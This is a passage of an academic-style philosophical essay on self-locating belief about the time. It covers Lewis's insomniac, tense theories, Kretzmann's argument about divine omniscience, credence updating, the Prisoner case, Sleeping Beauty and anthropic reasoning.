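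The time-slice and lasting-person versions draw the same distinctions among the insomniac's possibilities. A relation between people and times amounts to a set of triples of a world, a time and a person, which is how Ninan states the theory. Each possible slice also picks out one triple, made up of its world, its time and the person it belongs to, unless a time traveller is in two places at once. Lewis says that we "must recognize" that slices do the wondering, but anyone who lets a lasting person believe things at particular times need not accept this. His more modest claim when he introduces the case, that it can be "better understood" with slices, is easier to defend.

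Slices do make the theory simpler. Torre has to define self-ascribing a relation at *t* as believing at *t* that one *now* stands in it oneself. Believing that one stands in it to *t* isn't enough, since one may not know that the time is *t*. The endurantist's notion of self-ascription therefore includes both "I" and "now", while the version for slices needs only "I", because a momentary thing that knows which thing it is also knows what time it is.

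### Whether a slice can wonder

It is less clear that a time-slice can wonder what time it is. Lewis says that to wonder is to lack knowledge, and something that exists only for an instant can certainly lack knowledge. But things that can't wonder, such as pillows, lack knowledge too. Wondering what time it is also requires having the question in mind, and thinking "What time is it?" takes a second or so, which is longer than the slice exists.

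Lewis's theory of mind suggests an answer. He holds that beliefs and desires are whatever states play certain causal roles, and he allows that a thing can have properties through its relations to other things. A car can be moving at sixty miles an hour at an instant because of where it is just before and just after. Similarly, a slice might be wondering at an instant because of the slices before and after it. This seems a good answer, but it makes the slice's wondering depend on the longer-lived person it is part of, so the slice is hardly a thinker in its own right.

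The phrase "more-or-less momentary" leaves room for another answer, that slices last long enough to think. A five-second slice would have time to ask the question. But if it wondered which second it was, it would have the whole man's problem on a smaller scale, since it occupies all five. This matters for someone who wonders which tenth of a second it is, because a slice short enough to fit into one tenth is too short to ask, but not for the insomniac, who wants to know the hour and the minute.

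William Lane Craig, a philosopher of religion, objects to slices altogether. He argues that if slices are what think, then the "I" who finishes a sentence is not the one who began it, which is not how consciousness seems from the inside. Torre believes that perdurantists can answer such complaints and mostly already have. A perdurantist can say, for instance, that the whole person speaks the sentence by having successive slices speak parts of it. That is a fair answer about speech, but it also suggests that the whole person can wonder by having slices that wonder, and then Lewis's "not the continuant" is too strong.

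### Whether the missing knowledge is of a tensed fact

On both of Torre's versions, the insomniac does not know his own place in time. He might instead be missing a fact about time itself, namely that 3:49 is present. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such facts. On the A-theory, being past, present or future is a basic feature of events, and the present differs in kind from other times. On the B-theory, events are only earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and "now" works like "here". Torre says that a B-theorist gives 2007 no special status for being now, just as he himself gives Amherst none for being here. B-theorists can accept that people have tensed beliefs, which are beliefs that a person needs a word like "now" to express, while denying that there are tensed facts.

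Arthur Prior's *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), the best-known case for tense, argues that dates and tenseless verbs cannot express everything people say. Someone who says "Thank goodness that's over" after an ordeal does not mean that it is over before 11 p.m. on some date, because he could have said that while still dreading it. Many A-theorists infer that he is glad of a tensed fact, that the ordeal is past. Lewis, whose relief at the end of graduate admissions echoes Prior's example, attributes the relief to a time-slice that is glad of where it is in time, not of a further fact about the world.

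This explains the relief well, but it makes the waiting beforehand rather strange. Lewis says he wants something now that he will still want on Wednesday, when he will believe he has it. But Monday's slice wants to be past the chore and never will be, because it exists only on Monday. It could want a later slice of the same man to be past the chore, but it already knows that a later slice will be. An endurantist can say more simply that the same man waits and is later relieved.

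The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had a theory of self-ascription much like Lewis's but combined it with the A-theory. According to Torre, Chisholm held that to believe that an event is happening now is to attribute to oneself the property of being such that the event *is* happening, with the verb in the present tense. The insomniac, then, doesn't attribute to himself the property of being such that it is 3:49, which he has for one minute of the night. Because Chisholm takes tense to be real, he can explain this ignorance without time-slices.

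Craig argues that Lewis needs it too. A man tenselessly occupies every minute of his life, so ascribing 3:49 to himself does not tell him that it is 3:49 now. Torre sets out the argument as follows:

1. If the self-ascription theory is true, people either self-ascribe tensed properties or self-ascribe tenseless properties in a tensed way ("I *am now* at 3:49").
2. If they self-ascribe tensed properties, real tense is ineliminable.
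3. If they self-ascribe tenseless properties in a tensed way, real tense is ineliminable.
4. If real tense is ineliminable, the A-theory is true.
5. So if the self-ascription theory is true, the A-theory is true.

Torre does not contest premise 2, and premise 4 is true by definition, because Craig uses "real tense is ineliminable" to mean that reality is tensed. If slices are the believers, premise 1 is false. Torre imagines knowing all week that his building will be fumigated on Wednesday. On Wednesday he forgets what day it is, starts making breakfast at 8:00, smells fumes at 8:15 and leaves. The 8:15 slice self-ascribes the tenseless property of being simultaneous with the fumigation, and it has that property once and for all. Craig's remark about occupying many times does not apply to that slice.

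For enduring people, premise 1 is also false as it stands, because they self-ascribe relations. Craig could rewrite it to cover relations, and Torre would then accept it, since an enduring person self-ascribes relations in a tensed way. But Torre rejects premise 3 when it is rewritten to match. A shopper who realises that he himself is making a mess ascribes a property in an irreducibly personal way. Nobody concludes from this that the world contains irreducibly personal properties, such as being two feet from *me*, in addition to being two feet from a certain man. If "I" can be essential to a belief without a special fact to match it, then "now" can be too.

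An A-theorist could answer that time is unlike persons in this respect. Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, argues that the main arguments for a special "now" support a special "I" just as well. Yesterday's trip through airport security is not present to Conitzer in the way that writing the paper is, but neither is the breakfast that David is eating in Australia as Conitzer writes. This puts pressure on A-theorists who accept a special time but no special person, though Conitzer does not treat it as a refutation. It is compatible with both the B-theory and a view on which one person's experience at one time is metaphysically special.

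Even if there are tensed facts, the insomniac may know one and still not know the time. On the growing block theory, a form of the A-theory, the past is real, the future is not, and the present is the latest slice of reality. Builes (2020), in *Look At The Time!*, quotes Theodore Sider's objection that George Washington, in 1776, thinks that 1776 is present and is wrong, though his evidence is as good as ours. If people in the past are still thinking such things, the insomniac could know that 3:49 is present without knowing whether he himself is in the present. Presentists believe that only the present exists, so on their view he could work out his own place in time from the fact that 3:49 is present.

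Builes turns the objection into a test of the growing block theory. Two exact duplicates of a person live at different times in duplicate rooms, with "1" written on the outside of the earlier room and "2" on the outside of the later one. If all times are equally real, each should give probability 1/2 to being in room 1, assuming that people should divide their confidence equally between situations they cannot tell apart. On the growing block theory, there is some probability *g* that only the earlier room exists so far, so the probability of being in room 1 rises to *g* + (1 − *g*)/2 = (1 + *g*)/2. Seeing a "1" outside is therefore evidence for a growing block. Builes thinks the same holds for anyone who wakes up unsure whether it is Wednesday or Thursday and finds out that it is Wednesday.

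### A God who always knows the time

Norman Kretzmann asked in *Omniscience and Immutability* (1966) whether a being whose mind never changes could know what time it is. Gel and Flynn (2025) lay out his argument in *Revisiting Kretzmann's Argument that an Immutable God Can't Know Mutable Reality*. A perfect being never changes and knows everything, so it always knows what time it is. But "always knowing what time it is entails incessant change in the knower", so a perfect being would have to change, and therefore no perfect being can exist.

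Knowledge can change while the knower stays the same. In Gel and Flynn's example, a man knows that there is a cup of coffee in his kitchen until his daughter pours it down the sink. He no longer knows it, because it is no longer true, but nothing in him has changed. Keeping track of the time is different, because it seems to require a new belief every minute. If the insomniac believed all night that it was 3:49, he would be right for only one minute.

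One response is the B-theory, on which there is no moving present for God to follow. Kretzmann thought this "an inconceivably high price to pay", because it keeps God changeless by making everything else changeless too. Craig argues in *Omniscience, Tensed Facts, and Divine Eternity* that only a being in time can know tensed facts, but he grants that a B-theorist can escape the argument by denying that there are any. The insomniac shows that this escape is limited, because even if there are no tensed facts, he has a place in time and does not know what it is. A God who lasted through time in one unvarying state of mind would seem to be in the same position. The B-theory helps a God who is outside time, because such a God has no place in time to be ignorant of.

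Gel and Flynn note that Kretzmann later decided his own argument fails. They suggest that God's beliefs might depend partly on things outside God, so that the content of an unchanging divine state could change with the hour. But on the propositional account that Weber describes, the insomniac too is certain at every time *t* that the present time is *t*, and he still can't say what time it is. Content that changes with the hour is therefore not enough for knowing the time. Gel and Flynn could reply that God's way of knowing is radically unlike ours, which they already believe.

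Hector-Neri Castañeda, whose work on "he himself" influenced both Perry and Lewis, replied to Kretzmann in 1967. His reply, which Smith (1991) examines in *Castañeda's Quasi-Indicators and the Tensed Theory of Time*, relies on the principle that if X knows that Y knows something, then X knows it too. Suppose the Chrysler Building is 1,046 feet tall at time *t*₁, and by a later time, *t*₂, a workman has added a 40-foot antenna. At *t*₁ Kretzmann knows all this, and also knows that the workman knows at *t*₂ that the building is 1,086 feet tall *then*. By the principle, Kretzmann already knows what the workman will express by saying "Now the Chrysler Building is 1,086 feet tall". Kretzmann can therefore know about the change without changing his mind, and so could God.

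Smith objects that Kretzmann's knowledge includes nothing about which time is present. Patrick Grim made a similar point. Someone may know that at 10:00 Grim knows that a meeting is starting then, but not know that it is starting now, because he does not know that it is 10:00. Similarly, the insomniac may know that at 3:49 the stationmaster knows that the night train is leaving then. By the principle, he would then know everything the stationmaster knows, including what time it is, yet he may not know the time.

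Smith thinks that "then" leaves out the presentness that "now" ascribes to a time, but admits that ruling out other explanations of the failure would take more argument. Lewis's theory explains the failure without presentness. The stationmaster self-ascribes a place in time, and the insomniac can know that the stationmaster does this without self-ascribing that place himself.

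## Degrees of belief about what time it is

An insomniac who does not know the time usually has some idea of it. He may be fairly confident that it is after two and almost certain that it is not yet six. Philosophers represent such attitudes as credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If beliefs have centred contents, it is natural to spread credence over centred worlds. In 1979 Lewis asked what happens to decision theory if all attitudes are self-ascriptions, and he answered "very little". Centred worlds replace worlds, and the rest of the theory stays the same.

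For a single moment this seems right. The insomniac can weigh the chance that it is already six against the nuisance of getting up at four, just as he would weigh the chance of rain. The trouble starts when time passes. The standard Bayesian rule is conditionalization, on which someone who learns *E* changes his credence in any *A* as follows:

Cr₂(*A*) = Cr₁(*A* | *E*) = Cr₁(*A* and *E*) / Cr₁(*E*).

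If Cr₁(*A*) is 1, the ratio is 1 whatever *E* is, and if Cr₁(*A*) is 0, the ratio is 0, so certainties are permanent. This is harmless for fixed facts such as the atomic number of lead, but Perry's professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon, and under this rule he could never stop being certain of it. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, gives the example of someone watching an accurate clock, who would have to remain certain that it is 9:00 when the clock reads 9:01. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis acknowledged in a 1996 footnote that "very little" had been too optimistic.

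### Three ways to repair the rule

In *How to change one's mind*, Schwarz distinguishes belief changes that happen because people learn something about their situation from those that happen because their situation changes. The two nearly always occur together. Conditionalization is the rule for the first kind, and most repairs to it add a rule for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these repairs into three groups.

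Recentring translates old contents into new ones. On Namjoong Kim's version, a woman's credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday should match her credence on Wednesday that it was raining that day. Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, states a rule of this kind for someone who has only an inner sense of time to go by. Let *p*(*z*) be his credence that *z* hours have passed since he last considered the matter. Then

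Cr₂(now is *t*′) = the sum of Cr₁(now is *t*) × *p*(*z*) over all *t* and *z* with *t* + *z* = *t*′.

Suppose the insomniac hears midnight strike, and later gives credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to one, two and three hours having passed. After another stretch that feels just as long, his credences for two, three, four, five and six o'clock are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The rule describes how he gradually loses track of the time. It doesn't change his credence in any proposition, so he is as confident as before that it will rain at dawn.

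Michael Titelbaum saw a difficulty for such rules in the case of Rip, who is 0.7 confident on 4 July that it is raining today and then sleeps for an unknown number of days. When he wakes up, it is unclear what he should believe to degree 0.7. He can't simply be 0.7 confident that it rained yesterday, since he may have slept for a week. Spohn seems right to answer that if Rip knew the date when he fell asleep, he should be 0.7 confident that it rained on 4 July, and that he doesn't have to hold any belief about "yesterday" or "the day before" to that degree.

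Meacham's rule has people set their credences afresh each time, starting from the credences they ought to have with no evidence and then taking account of all their current evidence. A person can therefore come to give credence again to a possibility they had ruled out. In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas adopts a rule of this general kind as a working hypothesis, knowing of no comparably adequate alternative.

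There are two ways to extend the method to centred worlds. Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely and each contains two equally likely positions. Evidence then rules out one of the positions in A. If we conditionalize directly on centred worlds, the three remaining positions are equally likely, so A's probability drops to 1/3. Meacham prefers a rule that keeps A at 1/2, since both worlds are still possible, and assigns all of that probability to A's remaining position. One advantage of his rule is stability. Under the first rule, someone watching a clock might be evenly divided between A and B at 9:00 and favour A at 9:01, merely because her starting credences treated the two minutes differently.

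On Titelbaum's own approach, a person carries forward only credences in contents that the person is certain, at both times, have not changed truth value in between. This allows "It rains at 3:49" but rules out "it is raining now."

### The prisoner and the light

In Frank Arntzenius's Prisoner example (2003), an insomniac has a reason to care what time it is. At six in the evening, a jailer locks him in a cell with a light but no clock, and he lies awake watching the light. A fair coin toss determines whether he will go free. If the coin landed heads, he stays in prison and the light goes off at midnight. If it landed tails, he goes free and the light stays on all night.

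Let *q* be the credence that midnight has passed which his inner clock alone would give him. If the coin fell tails, the light is certainly on. If it fell heads, the light is on only if midnight has not yet come, which has credence 1 − *q*. So while he sees the light,

Cr(tails | light on) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − *q*)) = 1/(2 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.4 this is 0.625, and with *q* = 0.5 it is 2/3. Spohn also works out a version hour by hour. At 11 p.m., the prisoner's inner clock leaves him with a credence of 1/3 that it is midnight or later, and the light then makes him 3/5 confident that he will go free. If he checks the light at 1 a.m., his confidence is 36/41, or nearly 0.88.

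The result at 11 p.m. is odd because at six the prisoner was already certain that the light would be on at eleven. He has forgotten nothing, and the light is on as he expected, yet he has become more hopeful. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which a person who expects to stay rational should have a present credence equal to the average of the credences he expects to have later.

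John Collins devised a version in which the conflict can be calculated exactly. The prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly, but one is an hour ahead of the other. He knows that one of them is right and gives each an even chance. If the slower clock is right, the clocks will show 11:30 and 12:30 at 11:30. He will then give *q* = 1/2 to midnight having passed, and his credence in heads will be 1/3. If the faster clock is right, they will show 10:30 and 11:30 at that time, so he will know that midnight has not come, and his credence in heads will be 1/2. The average of these two future credences is 5/12, but his present credence in heads is 1/2.

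The conflict disappears if we pick out the later moment by something the prisoner can recognise, such as the slower clock reading 11:30. At that moment the light is on with probability 3/4, in which case his credence in heads is 1/3, and off with probability 1/4, in which case he is certain of heads. His average credence is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. If we instead use the moment when the true time is 11:30, the average is lower because the light is always on then, which excludes every case in which he sees that it has gone off.

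Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, defends conditionalization against the Prisoner case and opposes the popular view that the passing of time calls for new norms. He distinguishes two ways of acquiring a belief about the time. In a "mutation", a belief changes because its content has changed truth value, as when the professor stops believing that it is before noon. In a "discovery", someone finds out what was already the case, for example by asking what day it is. Bradley holds that mutations should not affect credences in propositions, and that conditionalization handles discoveries correctly.

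This fits the Prisoner well, because his hope comes from seeing the light, not just from the passing of time. We can describe what he learns as an ordinary proposition, that the light was on when it first felt to him like half past eleven. That proposition was certain to be true if the coin fell tails and had probability 1 − *q* if it fell heads, so conditionalizing on it gives 1/(2 − *q*) again. *Against Self-Location* (2024) calls this kind of uncertainty only "superficially" self-locating. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know what time it is, but, as with Emily and the noise in the night, each time he considers possible belongs to a different world.

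The professor's change of mind at noon still needs its own rule, even if it doesn't affect his other beliefs. In *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, Bradley argues that such changes favour Perry's account of belief over Lewis's simpler one. On Bradley's view, Perry's account explains more naturally how people keep their beliefs over time, and confirmation theory provides an independent reason for its extra complexity.

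### Sleeping Beauty

The prisoner has one night, whichever way the coin lands. The problem is harder when the coin also determines how many times a person wakes up and wonders what day it is. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, introduced philosophers to the best-known example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

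Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since the two wakings feel exactly alike and belong to the same world. If she learned instead that it was Monday, the researchers could just as well toss the coin after that waking, so her credence in heads should be 1/2, as for any fair coin not yet tossed. It follows that heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday are equally likely, so each gets 1/3.

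Lewis replied in 2001, accepting the first step but rejecting the second. He held that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, and that Beauty gets none when she wakes up, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Her credence in heads should therefore stay at 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out one of the tails wakings, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Lewis accepted that it should be 2/3 even if the coin has not yet been tossed. "Double halfers" such as Meacham keep her credence in heads at 1/2 before and after she learns the day, so they have to deny that she should conditionalize in the usual way on its being Monday.

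| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thirders** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Lewis** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| **Double halfers** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Elga agrees with Lewis that Beauty gets no new information, in the sense that she rules out no possible worlds. But the day is now relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, so her overall credence in heads must be below 1/2 as long as she gives some credence to Tuesday.

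Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Lewis's own principles rule out his answer. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. While she is dreaming, she does not know what day it is and has learned nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. That credence is split between heads-and-Monday and heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads-and-Monday is some number *x* below 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she can exclude heads-and-Tuesday. This is a discovery in Bradley's sense, and Lewis's followers let Beauty conditionalize on discoveries. Her credence in heads becomes *x*/(*x* + 1/2), less than 1/2. If she considered the four combinations of coin and day equally likely while dreaming, *x* is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

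A follower of Lewis can reply that Beauty has no dreams in the original story. But the dreams give her no information about the coin, so he would have to explain why they should affect what she believes about it.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, offers one way to do this. Most philosophers treat Beauty as someone who has lost track of time, like the prisoner. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, compares her instead to someone who splits in two, since if the coin lands tails, whatever she comes to believe on Monday she will believe again on Tuesday. The 2025 paper asks which way of updating she should expect to give her the most accurate beliefs. Let *h* be her credence in heads on waking, and measure its inaccuracy by the square of its distance from the truth, so that it is (1 − *h*)² if the coin lands heads and *h*² if it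 lands tails. If we average over the two tails wakings, the expected inaccuracy is

½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*²,

which is lowest at *h* = 1/2. If we add them up, it is

½(1 − *h*)² + *h*²,

which is lowest at *h* = 1/3. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends this result to every strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning any measure on which a person always expects her own credences to do better than any others.

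Schwarz prefers averaging, partly because adding would make people ever more confident of any theory on which they keep splitting into copies, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, even without any relevant evidence. But Schwarz agrees with the thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. On this view, a credence of 1/2 is the best policy for someone who may lose her memories, and a rational credence need not match what the present evidence supports.

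Ackermans objects that the averaging rule depends on irrelevant details. It gives 1/2 if the researchers erase Monday's memories only after tails, but 1/3 if they erase them either way, as in Lewis's version, and 3/7 if they erase every waking, as in Elga's. Worse, if they wake her on a million days after tails, and she learns the date at once on all but the first two, the rule makes her 0.999998 confident in heads whenever she does not know the date. Averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart would give 1/2 in all these cases. But if she cares equally about how accurate she will be once she learns that it is Monday, the revised rule gives about 0.42 on a standard measure. Since the defence of 1/2 has these problems, and Schwarz concedes the point about evidence, 1/3 seems the better answer.

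### A short night or a long one

The same disagreement arises in anthropic reasoning, which is about what people can infer from their existence as observers. Nick Bostrom named two rival assumptions. On the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if he were picked at random from his reference class, the group of observers he counts himself among. On the self-indication assumption, he should also take his own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Both assumptions can apply to moments of a life as well as to whole people.

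Suppose a fair coin determines whether a man lies awake for four hours or eight. He knows this, but has lost track of time, and every wakeful hour feels the same. If his reference class consists of the wakeful hours of that night, the self-sampling assumption leaves his credence in the short night at 1/2, so each of its hours gets 1/8 and each hour of the long night gets 1/16. The self-indication assumption gives each of the twelve possible hours 1/12, so the short night gets 4/12, or 1/3.

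Now he learns that he is within the first four hours. On the self-sampling assumption, a probability of 1/2 remains for the short night and 1/4 for the long one, so his credence in the short night rises to 2/3. On the self-indication assumption, four equally likely hours remain for each night, so his credence in the short night rises to 1/2. These are the numbers that Lewis and Elga, respectively, give for Beauty.

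Each assumption corresponds to a different way of choosing an hour. If the man's wife looked in at a random hour out of the eight and found him awake, she should give the short night 1/3, because she was twice as likely to find him awake on a long night. If she waited to learn how long the night was and then chose one of his wakeful hours, finding him awake would give her no evidence about its length, and she should stay at 1/2. But nobody chose the hour at which the man is wondering. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley argues that such cases are troublesome because of selection effects like these, not because of self-location. Bradley defends both the answer of 1/2 for Beauty and the Doomsday Argument, which treats human births much like the hours of the night. On the self-sampling assumption, people who learn that they are among the first hundred billion or so humans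 should become more confident that there will not be vastly more, just as the man's early hour favours the short night.

The self-sampling assumption has the drawback that its answer depends on the reference class. Suppose the man's reference class also includes the sixteen hours he is awake in the daytime. Wakeful hours of the night then make up 4/20 of the total if the night is short and 8/24 if it is long, and his credence in the short night falls from 1/2 to 3/8. As he adds more hours from outside the night, it approaches 1/3. The self-indication assumption gives 1/3 in every case, but it also favours a theory with a trillion times as many observers as its rival by a trillion to one before anyone has looked at the evidence for it.

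### When only the hour is in doubt

Lewis's original insomniac does not face this choice. Lewis presents him as uncertain about the time but not about which world is his, so he only has to divide his credence among the hours of a single night, without weighing a short night against a long one. Elga calls the rule for this a "highly restricted principle of indifference" and stated it more fully in 2004. As Ackermans puts the later version, a person should give equal credence to all the positions within a possible world that he might occupy and cannot tell apart by his experience. Lewis relied on the same equal division when he gave Beauty's two tails wakings 1/4 each.

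If the insomniac knows his world completely, and the only moments that feel exactly like this one are at 2:10 and 3:49, he should give 1/2 to each. If everything from two to four o'clock feels exactly the same, he should give 1/120 to each minute. The principle doesn't cover how to compare positions in different worlds, so thirders and halfers can both accept it. It fails if there are infinitely many such moments. The shares must add up to 1, but equal positive shares would add up to more than 1, and shares of zero would add up to zero on the usual rule for adding probabilities.

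Real insomniacs rarely consider every possible time equally likely. The man who heard midnight strike thought four o'clock more likely than two or six. His uneven credences depend on his ignorance of a fact about the world, namely how fast his inner clock is running tonight. If he knew every such fact, he would be unsure only among moments that feel exactly alike to him, and he should consider each of them equally likely.
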